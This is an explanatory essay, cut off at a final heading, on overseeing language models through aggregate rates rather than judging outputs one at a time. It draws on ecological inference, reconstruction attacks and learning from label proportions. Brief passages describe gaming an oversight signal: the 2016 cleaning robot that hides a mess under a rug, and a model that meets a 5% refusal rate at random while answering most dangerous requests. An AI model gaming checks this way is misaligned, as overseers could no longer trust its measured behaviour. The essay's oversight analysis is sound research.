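# Overseeing AI behaviour through aggregate constraints instead of case-by-case judgments

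## What does it mean to oversee a model by its aggregates?

An overseer checks and corrects a language model's behaviour, and may be a person, a team or another program. In case-by-case judgment, the overseer reads one output at a time and decides whether it is true, safe or useful. The overseer can also measure many outputs together, for example by finding the share of answers that are refusals, the proportion of claims that are false, or the average harm of a response. An aggregate constraint is a requirement on a measurement of this kind.

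An overseer who has judged every output can calculate any rate by counting the verdicts. An overseer who has only the rate knows how often outputs are wrong, but not which ones. In other settings, machine-learning researchers had asked whether a rate alone is enough to correct a model, well before anyone raised the question for AI safety.

### Output distributions and two kinds of constraint

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The same prompt can therefore produce many responses, some common and some rare. The possible responses and their probabilities make up the model's output distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat any one response as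 a single draw from this distribution. They estimate the distribution by running the task many times, with the same prompt and settings and no memory carried over, and dividing the number of times each response appears by the number of runs.

A single response shows very little of this. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes "Elara Voss", a name that language models give to invented characters far more often than one would expect, although it appeared in no public record or published text before 2023. Nothing is wrong with any one story about Elara, so a reader notices the problem only after reading several.

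*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses two examples to distinguish pointwise constraints from distributional ones. Suppose a publisher wants every text from a model to be about sports. This constraint is pointwise because each text either meets it or breaks it, so an overseer can check the texts one at a time. If the publisher also wants half of the texts to mention a female character, that constraint is distributional. No single text can meet or break it, because a text is acceptable with or without a female character.

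A model can satisfy a constraint on individual answers and miss a constraint on their aggregate within the same task. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to pick among five options, with a 50% chance each for the first and the last and no chance for the three in between. The model picked the first option in all 200 calls. Each answer was permissible, but together they were far from the even split requested.

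A required rate of 100% (or 0%) binds every output, while any rate in between leaves open which outputs are the exceptions. A requirement on the average of a graded quantity leaves the same freedom. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, point out that a model may satisfy a safety constraint on average and still violate it significantly on some inputs, particularly those that are hard or underrepresented in the training data.

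### Why an overseer may have only the aggregate

Sometimes individual cases are too hard or too expensive to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) recommends better-trained judges and better review interfaces for such tasks, but expects them to fall short because human judgement is limited. An overall rate can be easier to estimate than the right verdict in each case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond the ability of any single expert by using complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without supplying the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem is not the heart but have no idea what it is. The method combines many such labels into an unbiased estimate of how well an AI system performs, without a full set of correct answers.

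Privacy is another reason. Elections publish regional totals but keep individual votes secret. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce learning from label proportions, the branch of machine learning that tries to predict individual labels from group totals. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) traces the field's motivation to privacy and legal restrictions, the cost of supervision, and measuring instruments too coarse to label single items.

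AI companies now put overseers in the same position. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with its model Claude. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. This protected users, but Anthropic acknowledged that a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Apple goes further for some of its AI features. Participating devices mix random answers into their reports, so Apple can learn which prompts are popular without learning what any particular device sent.

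Some properties also belong only to a group of cases, so an overseer could not find them in a single case even with unlimited time and full access. Examples are the balance between men and women in a set of biographies, and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A single answer at that confidence, right or wrong, gives an overseer almost no evidence of calibration. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that attach a confidence to each decision, quotes a vendor's statement that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". The vendor also wrote that outcomes with probability 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. That claim applies to every case in the group, so a few errors are enough to refute it, and four of the 728 Portuguese answers given at full confidence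 were wrong.

Diversity, too, can only be measured across a group of responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) draws 50 responses to each query and computes their pairwise similarity. The result also depends on which responses are grouped together. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the earlier findings and separates three measurements: how varied each of 15 models is on its own, how much the models' typical responses differ, and how varied all 750 responses are when pooled. The pool could be varied even if all 15 models were repetitive, as long as each repeated something different.

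Misuse can also be visible only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the tool behind the 2026 pilot, reports that the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke its usage policy, even though no individual conversation did.

### The goal itself, or a stand-in

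An aggregate can be the overseer's goal itself, as with the publisher who wants half of the texts to mention a woman. It can also be a proxy for being right in each case, as with an analyst who has regional vote totals and wants to predict how individuals voted.

A simple test usually shows whether the aggregate is itself the goal. If one output has a property and another lacks it, the overseer should not mind swapping which one has it, since the total stays the same. For *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked each of six models for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D so that test-takers could not exploit a pattern. The models showed a strong bias towards some positions. This is a failure of the set as a whole, because it does not matter whether the answer to question 12 is at B or D as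 long as the set is even. But if 95% of the answers marked as correct really are correct, it matters a great deal which questions make up the other 5%, because a student will learn something false from each of them.

When the aggregate is the goal, a model that meets the target has done what the overseer asked, and the remaining doubts are about measurement, such as whether the classifier that detects female characters is accurate. When the aggregate is a stand-in, meeting the target is only evidence, possibly weak, that the model is behaving as the overseer wants. For example, an overseer might believe that 5% of requests to a model are dangerous and therefore require it to refuse 5% of them. If the overseer is right, 500 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A model that refuses 500 requests at random meets the requirement exactly, but on average it refuses only 25 of the dangerous ones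 and answers the other 475.

Some aggregate constraints can be either a goal in themselves or a proxy for another goal, depending on who imposes them. An insurer who pays for the total damage a system causes cares directly about average harm. A regulator who wants no user to receive dangerous advice may use the same average as a proxy because it is what the regulator can measure.

Technical work on aggregates divides along this line too, so it is easy to misapply a result from one side to the other. Khalifa and colleagues aim only to meet target values for certain averages. They accept any output distribution that does so, preferring the one closest to the original model. Ma and colleagues use proportions only as training data for a classifier that is meant to label individual items correctly. The fact that a method reliably produces a chosen rate is not, on its own, a reason to think that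 the right cases make up that rate.

### The 2016 proposal

The idea entered AI safety through a short passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read research agenda on accidents in machine learning. One of the five practical problems it set out was scalable oversight, the problem of ensuring that a system behaves well when evaluating the true objective takes too many resources for its designers to do it often.

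Their example was an office-cleaning robot. The designers might want to know how happy a user would be with the robot's work after inspecting it for a few hours. No one has that much time for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can then satisfy the signal without meeting the real objective, for example by hiding a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues focused mostly on one remedy, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to perform well on all of them.

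They then listed two other approaches, of which "distant supervision" is relevant here. Instead of evaluating a few of a system's decisions, the overseer could supply "useful information about the system's decisions in the aggregate", or noisy hints about the correct evaluations. For aggregate information, they pointed to generalized expectation criteria, an existing technique for building known averages into training. A user might tell the system, for example, that sentences contain at least one noun on average. For noisy hints, they cited DeepDive, a system whose users write rules that each generate many unreliable labels. By the exchange test, the noun statistic is a stand-in, because a user who supplies it wants the nouns identified correctly and would not be satisfied if the system matched the average by labelling the wrong words as nouns.

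Methods of this type generally assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same source and no case influences another. Amodei and colleagues warned that this assumption may fail for agents, which act over a series of steps and receive more interactive feedback. An agent's early actions shape the situations it meets later, so its errors can cluster. If a coding agent works through 100 jobs of 50 steps each, with a known error rate of 2% per step, the 100 faulty steps could be one slip in every job, or they could be two jobs in which a mistake at the first step corrupted all the rest. The error rate is the same in both cases, though an overseer would want to respond to them very differently.

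Later work on scalable oversight has shifted the emphasis from the overseer's time to the overseer's competence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) credits the 2016 agenda but defines the aim as supervision that stays effective once models pass broadly human-level performance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists, as examples of current proposals, recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems; debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge; and iterated amplification, which builds up answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. All three try to improve the verdict on a single hard case, and the examples do not include population-level statistics.

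### A thousand claims

Suppose a language model has produced 1,000 factual claims. The overseer knows that 300 of them are false but not which ones, perhaps because an outside body holds the answer key and publishes only the total.

The 1,000 claims form a bag, a group of cases for which only the totals or proportions of the labels are known. The labels here are "true" and "false", and the label proportion for "false" is 0.3. If the outside body published a separate total for each batch of 100 claims, the overseer would have ten bags instead of one.

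A feature function is a rule that gives each output a number. Let *f* be 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The average of a feature function over the output distribution is called a moment, written E[*f*]. In this example, E[*f*] = 0.3. This treats the rate in one batch, 300 in 1,000, as the model's long-run rate, though the two could differ slightly. The publisher's two requirements are a moment of 1.0 for "is about sports" and 0.5 for "mentions a female character".

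A moment can also be the average of a product of features. Let *g* be 1 if a claim states a drug dose and 0 otherwise, and suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims state doses, so E[*g*] = 0.2. The product *fg* is 1 only for false claims that state a dose. If the overseer learns that E[*fg*] = 0.12, then 120 of the 200 dose claims (60%) are false, compared with 180 of the other 800 (22.5%). The overseer still cannot identify any individual false claim, but can check the dose claims first because they are more likely to be false.

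The last term is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit the overseer's observations, given unlimited data. If the overseer knows E[*g*] and E[*fg*], the error rate among dose claims is identifiable. If the overseer knows only the overall error rate of 30%, it is not, even if the overseer also knows which claims state doses, because all 200 of them could be false or none of them could. The truth of any particular claim, such as number 17, is not identifiable from the 30% either. Swapping its label with that of a claim with the opposite label leaves the total at 300 false claims, so measuring the total more precisely would not show whether claim 17 is true.

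## What does an aggregate reveal about a single case?

Suppose the overseer knows that 300 of the 1,000 claims are false but not which ones. A checker, either a person or a program, reads every claim and flags the ones it judges false. The overseer can test the checker only by comparing the number of flags with 300.

### Three checkers with the same flag rate

Three checkers each review the same 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, and each flags exactly 300. The first flags all the false claims and no true ones. The second flags claims at random, so about 90 of its flags fall on false claims and about 210 on true ones, and it misses about 210 false claims. The third flags only true claims.

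| Checker | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | False claims missed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 (100%) |
| Random (expected) | 90 | 210 | 210 | 580 (58%) |
| Perverse | 0 | 300 | 300 | 400 (40%) |

An overseer can use any of the three checkers to forecast how many flags a human reviewer will have to read. But the choice of checker matters a great deal for finding the false claims, and the flag rate doesn't help the overseer choose.

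The matching rate guarantees a minimum accuracy. Because there are as many flags as false claims, each flag on a true claim leaves one false claim unflagged. If *h* of the flags fall on false claims, the checker makes 2 × (300 − *h*) mistakes and gets 400 + 2*h* claims right. Since *h* can be anything from 0 to 300, accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. The minimum is higher when errors are rare, but a checker can reach it without finding any of them. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, a checker that put all 20 flags on true claims would still be right on 96% of the claims.

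### Splitting the claims into two groups

Now suppose the overseer learns that 90% of the claims in a small group of 250 are false, and 10% of the claims in the remaining group of 750. That makes 225 false claims in the small group and 75 in the large one, or 300 in all, as before. The overseer accepts only a checker that flags that many claims in each group.

The small group has only 25 true claims, so at least 200 of its 225 flags must fall on false ones. At worst, the checker flags all 25 true claims and misses 25 false ones, which makes 50 mistakes. The large group has 675 true claims, so all 75 of its flags could fall on true ones. The checker would then miss all 75 false claims too, which makes 150 mistakes. Across both groups, the checker makes at most 200 mistakes, so it is right on at least 800 of the 1,000 claims.

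The second rate raises the minimum from 40% to 80%, but almost all of the assurance about false claims applies to the small group. A checker that matched both rates by flagging at random within each group would be right on 82% of claims on average, but it would find only seven or eight of the 75 false claims in the large group. An overseer could do better by ignoring the rates and flagging the whole small group and nothing in the large one. That gives 225 + 675 = 900 correct verdicts, although the flag rates are then 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%.

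The split helps because the two groups differ so much. If the overseer had instead divided the claims into ten batches of 100, and each batch had 30 false claims, a checker could match all ten totals and still be right on only 40%. A group's rate says most about its members when it is close to 0% or 100%. (Methods that learn to label individual items from group proportions also use the content of each item, which these counts leave out.)

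### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed, because censuses and elections report totals by area. They call it ecological inference, where "ecological" refers to data about a place or group instead of a person.

W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to show how much a correlation across regions can differ from the same correlation among individuals. Across the country's nine census divisions, the share of residents who were Black had a correlation of 0.946 with the share who were illiterate. Among individuals, the correlation was only 0.203. Divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), but foreign-born individuals were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (about 9.9% against 3.1%). This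 reversal can happen if immigrants settle mainly in regions where other residents are unusually literate.

Robinson traced the gap to the census tables. For each area, they gave row and column totals, such as the number of foreign-born people and the number of illiterate people, but many different numbers of foreign-born illiterate people fit the same totals. Inferring an individual relationship from a group relationship became known as the ecological fallacy.

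An overseer can easily misjudge how a checker treats individual claims by looking only at totals. Suppose a checker reviews ten equal batches of claims. The share of false claims rises from 5% in the first batch to 50% in the last, and the checker flags the same share of claims in each batch. The correlation across batches is a perfect 1.0, so the checker appears to respond to falsehood. Yet every flagged claim could be true, since each batch has at least as many true claims as false ones.

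Three years after Robinson, Duncan and Davis worked out exactly how much the totals do settle. Let *T* be the share of claims in a group that are false and *X* the share that the checker flags. The share of flagged claims that are false must then lie between

max(0, (*T* − (1 − *X*)) / *X*) and min(1, *T* / *X*).

The lower limit applies when as many flags as possible fall on true claims. In the small group both shares are 0.9, so the lower limit is 0.8 / 0.9, or 200 of the 225 flags. In the large group both are 0.1, and the limits are 0 and 1, so they rule out no possible value.

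King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, showed that the limits for a whole population are tightest when an analyst calculates them for the smallest available groups and then takes a weighted average. In one of his examples, a Pennsylvania state senate district with 250 precincts, Hispanic turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100% based on the district totals alone. The precinct totals narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 43.7%, which is still too wide for most purposes.

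### Filling the gap with assumptions

Analysts add an assumption to get a single estimate instead of a range. The best-known method, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, assumes that members of a group behave the same way on average wherever they live, apart from chance variation. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if each group's rate is exactly the same everywhere, totals from only two areas are enough to calculate the rates.

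The claims about drug doses show how much work the assumption does. Suppose the 1,000 claims, of which 200 state doses, come in two batches of 500:

- The first batch has 20 dose claims and 120 false claims.
- The second batch has 180 dose claims and 180 false claims.

Let *a* be the error rate for dose claims and *b* the rate for the rest. If both rates are the same in the two batches, then 20*a* + 480*b* = 120 and 180*a* + 320*b* = 180. The only solution is *a* = 60% and *b* = 22.5%. Without that assumption, the model could have gotten every dose right, since each batch has enough other claims to account for all its errors, or it could have gotten all 200 doses wrong.

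The neighbourhood model gives a different answer because it assumes that all members of an area behave alike, whichever group they belong to. Applied to the two batches, it puts the error rate for dose claims at about 35%. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that Goodman's method can go wrong when a group's behaviour varies with its surroundings, and that the neighbourhood model can go wrong when groups in the same area behave differently. An overseer who has only the totals cannot tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

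Estimates made from aggregate data are sometimes impossible. King described a 1994 federal court case over election districts in Ohio, in which the court needed to know whether Black and white residents voted differently. In District 42, the Democratic candidate had received 19,896 votes, and anywhere from none to all of them could have come from Black voters. An expert witness used a version of Goodman's method to estimate that 109.63% of Black voters had supported the Democrat. More than half of the witness's 23 estimates for Ohio districts were above 100%.

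King's method keeps every estimate within the Duncan and Davis limits. Given a precinct's totals, if one group's turnout was higher, the other's must have been lower, so the possible pairs of turnout rates form a line on a graph. King assumed that the true pairs from all precincts cluster around one point, following a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The method estimates that cluster from all the precincts together, then treats the part of each precinct's line nearest the cluster's centre as the most likely. In its basic form, it also assumes that a group's turnout is unrelated to its share of the precinct and that precincts do not influence one another.

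Critics concentrated on the assumption about a group's share. In *If the Assumption Fits*, Cho constructed six precincts in which 62% of minority voters and 43% of majority voters supported Bill Clinton. Goodman's method estimated these figures at 90% and 20%, and King's at 77% and 30%. Both were wrong because minority voters were more numerous in Democratic-leaning precincts, where both groups supported Clinton more. Separating the precincts by political leaning removes the problem, but the analyst has to know to use that variable. In simulations where only this assumption failed, King's estimates for one group were on average 25 standard errors from the truth, so the method also greatly overstated its precision.

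King acknowledged that no method would be accurate every time, and his book offers diagnostics and ways to add variables. The statistician David Freedman and colleagues reviewed the book in *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (reprinted in 2009). They reported that on data with known answers, King's results were far from the truth and his diagnostics were unreliable. King later co-wrote *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, which gives ranges instead of single estimates and tests them on 8,430 datasets with known answers.

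Recent work has clarified the assumptions but still depends on them. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows that group averages across many areas are identifiable if, among areas alike in certain measured respects, a group's behaviour is unrelated to its share of the population or the size of the area. The 1968 presidential election shows what can go wrong when this condition fails. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with more Black residents, but a survey of the former Confederate states found that only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted chose him. The extra support came from white voters in those counties. Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several methods on election data with known answers, and all of them tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted.

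Even when the condition holds, it identifies only an average across areas. It does not identify the rates within any one area, because each area provides one equation with two or more unknowns. Similarly, an overseer with a sound estimate that 60% of dose claims are false would still not know how many are false in today's batch, or which ones.

Elzayn and colleagues use a more modest method that may suit an overseer better. They assume only the direction of certain differences, or that two differences run in the same direction, and accept a range instead of a single estimate. In a study of Covid-19 vaccination in US counties, this method put the vaccination rate at 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range calculated from the totals alone. However, they used individual records for about a million people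 to support the assumption. An overseer would also need some case-by-case judgments to justify such an assumption about a model.

### When overlapping totals settle every case

So far each claim has belonged to only one group at a time. If groups overlap, their totals alone can be enough to label every claim, with no assumption about how the claims behave.

Suppose there are three claims, A, B and C, and the overseer learns how many are false in each pair: one in A and B, one in B and C, and two in A and C. A and C must both be false, so B is true. Neither of the first two totals shows which claim is false on its own, but the three totals together determine whether each claim is true.

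In general, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if claim *i* is false and 0 if it is true. Each group total is then a linear equation in these unknowns. In a tutorial on recovering people's citizenship from counts, the privacy software project OpenDP writes all the totals as a matrix multiplied by a column of the unknowns. Each row represents a group, with a 1 for each claim in the group and a 0 for every other claim. If there are 1,000 claims and 1,000 of the equations are independent, meaning none follows from the others, the equations have exactly one solution.

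Separate groups cannot supply 1,000 equations for 1,000 claims unless each group is a single claim. Swapping the labels of two claims within a group changes no total, but an overlapping group that includes only one of them rules out that swap. Fewer than 1,000 totals can sometimes be enough to determine every label, because each label can only be 0 or 1. But a total has at most 1,001 possible values, so 100 totals have fewer possible combinations than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labelling 1,000 claims. If any combination of labels is possible, the overseer needs at least 101 totals.

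Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that this kind of reconstruction can work even when every total is slightly wrong. Their database has *n* entries, each 0 or 1. An attacker picks any subset and learns how many 1s it contains, with an error of at most *E*.

In their first result, the attacker has unlimited time. The attacker asks for the total of every possible subset, then chooses any list of entries whose totals are all within *E* of the answers. That list can differ from the true one in at most 4*E* places. The entries that are 1 in the attacker's list and 0 in the true list form one of the subsets the attacker asked about. The two lists' totals for that subset differ by its full size, yet both are within *E* of the same answer, so the subset has at most 2*E* entries. By the same argument, at most 2*E* entries are 0 in the attacker's list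 and 1 in the true list. If the totals for the 1,000 claims were each off by up to 5, the overseer would mislabel at most 20 claims.

No one could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The second result, as *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) restates it, needs only about *n* log² *n* random subsets, which is tens of thousands for 1,000 claims. The attacker lets each entry be any number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming to find values that fit the answers, and rounds them. This recovers all but a small fraction of the entries, provided the errors are small compared with √*n*. If two lists differ in a fixed share of their entries, their totals for a random subset typically differ by an amount on the order of √*n*. Errors much smaller than that cannot hide the difference across so many subsets. For 1,000 claims √*n* is about 32,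 but this is not a cut-off, because the theorem describes only how the tolerable error grows with *n*.

Later researchers improved on these figures. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) lists one attack that needs only on the order of *n* queries and another, using weighted totals, that works even if almost 24% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* describes a 2018 attack on a real system, Diffix, which adds noise to its answers to protect privacy. The attack used totals over random subsets, with noise of standard deviation 4. It perfectly recovered the data in all four ranges of client records it targeted, one of which had 73 entries.

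Privacy researchers regard the recovery of individual cases from aggregates as a failure. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's warning that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". An overseer trying to find false claims, however, would want to recover individual cases. Noise or query limits strong enough to protect individual users would therefore also prevent the overseer from doing so.

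Reconstruction requires a way to form the right groups and a source of accurate totals, and an overseer may lack one or both. The main obstacle in the Diffix attack was specifying random subsets of records. An overseer who can group claims only by topic and length cannot separate two claims that match on both. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the 2003 theory does not make every database uniquely recoverable, since many databases may fit the same published statistics. An outside body that holds the answer key but keeps it private can supply accurate totals. But if no one can judge the claims at all, there may be no one who can count the false ones in thousands of chosen subsets.

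What an aggregate reveals about a single case therefore depends on the combination of how many groups there are, how they overlap and how precise their totals are. Suppose the overseer receives a running total of false claims after each of the 1,000 claims. If the totals are exact, subtracting each from the next labels every claim correctly. If each total may be off by one, the overseer could mislabel 600 claims. This can happen when every false claim is followed by a true one, because swapping the labels in each such pair changes no running total by more than one. The overseer's accuracy would then be 40%, the same as the perverse checker's. With totals for every possible subset and the same possible error of one, the overseer would mislabel at most four claims.

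## When do group proportions suffice to learn individual labels?

Counts alone rarely show which claims are false, but an overseer who cannot tell whether a claim is true can usually still read it and see, for example, whether it cites a source. Learning from label proportions combines this visible content with the totals. The cases are divided into groups, called bags. For each bag, the learner sees every case and the proportion with a given label, but no individual labels. It must then produce a classifier that labels single cases correctly, including cases from outside the bags. The bags normally do not overlap, so the totals alone cannot determine every label, whereas in a reconstruction attack they can.

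*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* attributes the recent revival of interest to web advertising. To protect privacy, browsers such as Safari and Firefox now report only how many purchases followed a batch of clicks, not which clicks led to them. Advertisers still need a prediction for each click to set their bids in online auctions.

### Two bags and two equations

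Take a new set of 1,000 claims in two bags of 500. The overseer knows that 80% of the first bag and 30% of the second are false. Reading the claims shows that 310 in the first bag (62%) and 185 in the second (37%) cite no source. Let *a* be the share of false claims that cite no source, and *b* the share of true claims that cite none. If both shares are the same in the two bags, then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.62

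0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.37.

Multiplying the upper equation by 0.7 and the lower by 0.2, then subtracting, gives 0.5*a* = 0.36. So 72% of false claims cite no source, and substituting this back gives 22% for true claims.

The overseer can now estimate how likely an individual claim is to be false. The second bag has 150 false claims, of which 108 (72%) should be among the 185 without a source. An unsourced claim in that bag is therefore false with probability 58%, and a sourced one with probability 13%. A single feature makes a weak classifier, but the same calculation works for any number of features. Quadrianto and colleagues published a general form of it in 2008. Their method estimates the average features of each class from the average features of each bag, then fits a classifier to those estimates.

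The calculation assumes that a feature is equally common within a class in both bags. Suppose instead that 42% of the true claims in the second bag cite no source, perhaps because they are about everyday matters. The unsourced share of that bag would then be 51%, and the same equations would give 66% for false claims and 44% for true ones. Both figures look plausible, and the mistake can't be detected from these two bags alone. A third bag with a different proportion of false claims would add another equation, which might be inconsistent with the first two.

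The bags must also differ in their proportions of false claims. If half the claims in each bag are false, both equations have the same left-hand side, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. Suppose 47% of the claims in each bag cite no source. Then *a* = 72% and *b* = 22% fit, but so do *a* = 22% and *b* = 72%, or 47% for both. No amount of data from such bags would show whether missing sources are a sign of falsehood, a sign of truth or neither. Nearly equal proportions make the estimates very sensitive to error. With bags that are 52% and 48% false, an error of one percentage point in the first bag's unsourced share moves the estimate of *a* by 13 points, compared with 1.4 points in the original example.

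Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, found this problem in real data. They trained a linear classifier on 1994 census records for 32,561 people, giving it the proportion of each group that earned more than $50,000 but not which individuals did. When they divided people into five groups by family relationship, the classifier was wrong about 18.6% of people, compared with 24.2% for a baseline that gave everyone their group's majority label. When they divided people into five groups by race, the classifier's error was 24.0%, barely better than the baseline's 24.3%. Yu and colleagues explain that the racial groups contained very similar mixes of people, so most of the groups were redundant.

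### Training on bags formed at random

Most of the theory concerns bags formed by shuffling the cases. Shuffling protects the assumption about features because it doesn't tend to concentrate particular kinds of false claim in particular bags. But it also removes any systematic difference between bags. If 30% of all claims are false, every random bag has an expected proportion of 30%, and the learner can use only chance differences. These are typically about 14 percentage points in bags of 10 but only 1.4 points in bags of 1,000. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, point out that some earlier methods would fail on random bags because they need bags whose underlying proportions differ.

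Proportion matching is the simplest way to train on such data. The classifier gives each claim in a bag a probability of being false. The training program averages those probabilities, compares the average with the known proportion, and adjusts the classifier to shrink the difference. It repeats this many times for every bag. If three of a bag's ten claims are false, a classifier that gives every claim a 30% probability fits that bag as well as one that identifies the three false claims. It fits badly across many bags, though, because a uniform 30% can't match both the bags with five false claims and the bags with one.

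A different approach tries to recover the training signal that individual labels would have given. Training normally lowers the average loss over labelled cases, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate that average from bags. Its method, EasyLLP, starts by giving each case a label drawn at random from its bag.

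If the bag has *k* cases, the borrowed label is the case's own with probability 1/*k*. Otherwise it belongs to another case, and because the bags are random, it has no connection with the content of the case that borrowed it. It is simply "false" with the overall probability *p*. The expected loss with borrowed labels is therefore

(1/*k*) × (loss with the true label) + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (loss with a label drawn at the overall rate).

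The learner can calculate the final term without individual labels. Subtracting it and multiplying by *k* gives an unbiased estimate of the true loss, one that is right on average.

Multiplying by *k* also magnifies the noise from the random draw. EasyLLP reduces this noise by averaging over all the labels that a case could have borrowed. For a bag whose proportion of false claims is *α*, the estimated loss for each case becomes

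The loss is *w* × (loss if the claim is false) + (1 − *w*) × (loss if it is true), where *w* = *k*(*α* − *p*) + *p*.

With bags of 10 and an overall rate of 30%, a bag with five false claims has *w* = 2.3, so the other weight is −1.3. Negative weights are necessary for the estimate to be right on average, but they cause trouble in practice because some common losses have no upper limit. With such a loss, a classifier can push the estimate far below zero by calling every claim in this bag false with near certainty.

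The variance of this estimate still grows with *k*. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* removes that growth by using deviations from averages. Its loss for a bag is the average loss the classifier would have if labels were random at the overall rate *p*, plus a correction. The correction is the deviation of the bag's proportion of false claims from *p*, multiplied by the deviation of the bag's total score from its usual value. A case's score is the loss if it is false minus the loss if it is true. A good classifier gives false claims low scores, so bags with unusually many false claims have unusually low totals, and the correction lowers the loss. As bags get larger, the deviation in the proportion shrinks like 1/√*k* while the deviation in the total score grows like √*k*, so their product stays about the same size.

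### What is one proportion worth?

Theorists measure success by regret, the amount by which a classifier's average loss on new cases exceeds that of the best classifier the learner could have chosen. The table shows how fast regret falls for *n* cases in random bags of size *k*, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column restates each rate in terms of the number of bags, *m* = *n*/*k*.

| Setting | Rate for *n* cases | Rate for *m* bags |
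|---|---|---|
| Any bounded loss (2023) | *k*/√*n* | √(*k*/*m*) |
| Squared loss, correct classifier among the candidates (2024) | *k*³/*n* | *k*²/*m* |
| Squared loss, correct classifier among the candidates (2025) | *k*/*n* | 1/*m* |
| Squared loss, no such guarantee (2025) | √(*k*/*n*) | 1/√*m* |
| Individual labels, with and without the guarantee | 1/*n* and 1/√*n* | 1/(*mk*) and 1/√(*mk*) |

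Here the "correct classifier" is the one that gives the true probability of each label. The 2025 rates for squared loss come from Busa-Fekete and colleagues, and *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* extends them to many other losses. If an overseer has *n* = 100,000 claims in bags of *k* = 100, then, ignoring constant factors, *k*/√*n* is about 0.32, which is nearly useless, while √(*k*/*n*) is about 0.03.

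In terms of the number of bags, *m*, the 2025 rates are 1/*m* and 1/√*m*, the same as for a learner with *m* individually labelled cases. One proportion is therefore about as useful for training as one label, whatever the size of the bag. If an overseer learns the number of false claims in each of ten batches of 100, those ten totals help about as much as ten individually checked claims.

A bag's total reflects all *k* of its labels but provides only as much information as one individual label. Each label can change the total by one, but the sum of the other labels varies by an amount on the order of √*k*, which mostly hides that change. Each label therefore contributes about 1/*k* of the information it would carry on its own, and the *k* contributions add up to about one label's worth.

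Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general. In their proof, a learner must choose between two candidate classifiers, one of which is correct. If both predict the same overall rate of false claims and differ only in which claims they label false, some problems require a number of cases proportional to *k*. The learner's best strategy is to see which candidate predicts the higher total in each bag and check whether the actual totals tend to fall on that side.

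If the candidates predict different overall rates, however, on the order of 1/Δ² cases are enough, where Δ is the difference between the rates, and larger bags do not increase that number. If one candidate labels 30% of claims false and the other labels 40% false, the learner needs on the order of 100 cases, whether they come in bags of 20 or 100. Totals are efficient for rejecting a classifier with the wrong rate but inefficient for choosing between classifiers that flag different claims at the same rate.

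The lower bound describes the hardest problems, not every dataset. If content almost determines the label, a partly trained classifier can predict most of the labels in a bag, which reduces the noise around the labels it has not yet learned.

### When matching the totals means matching the cases

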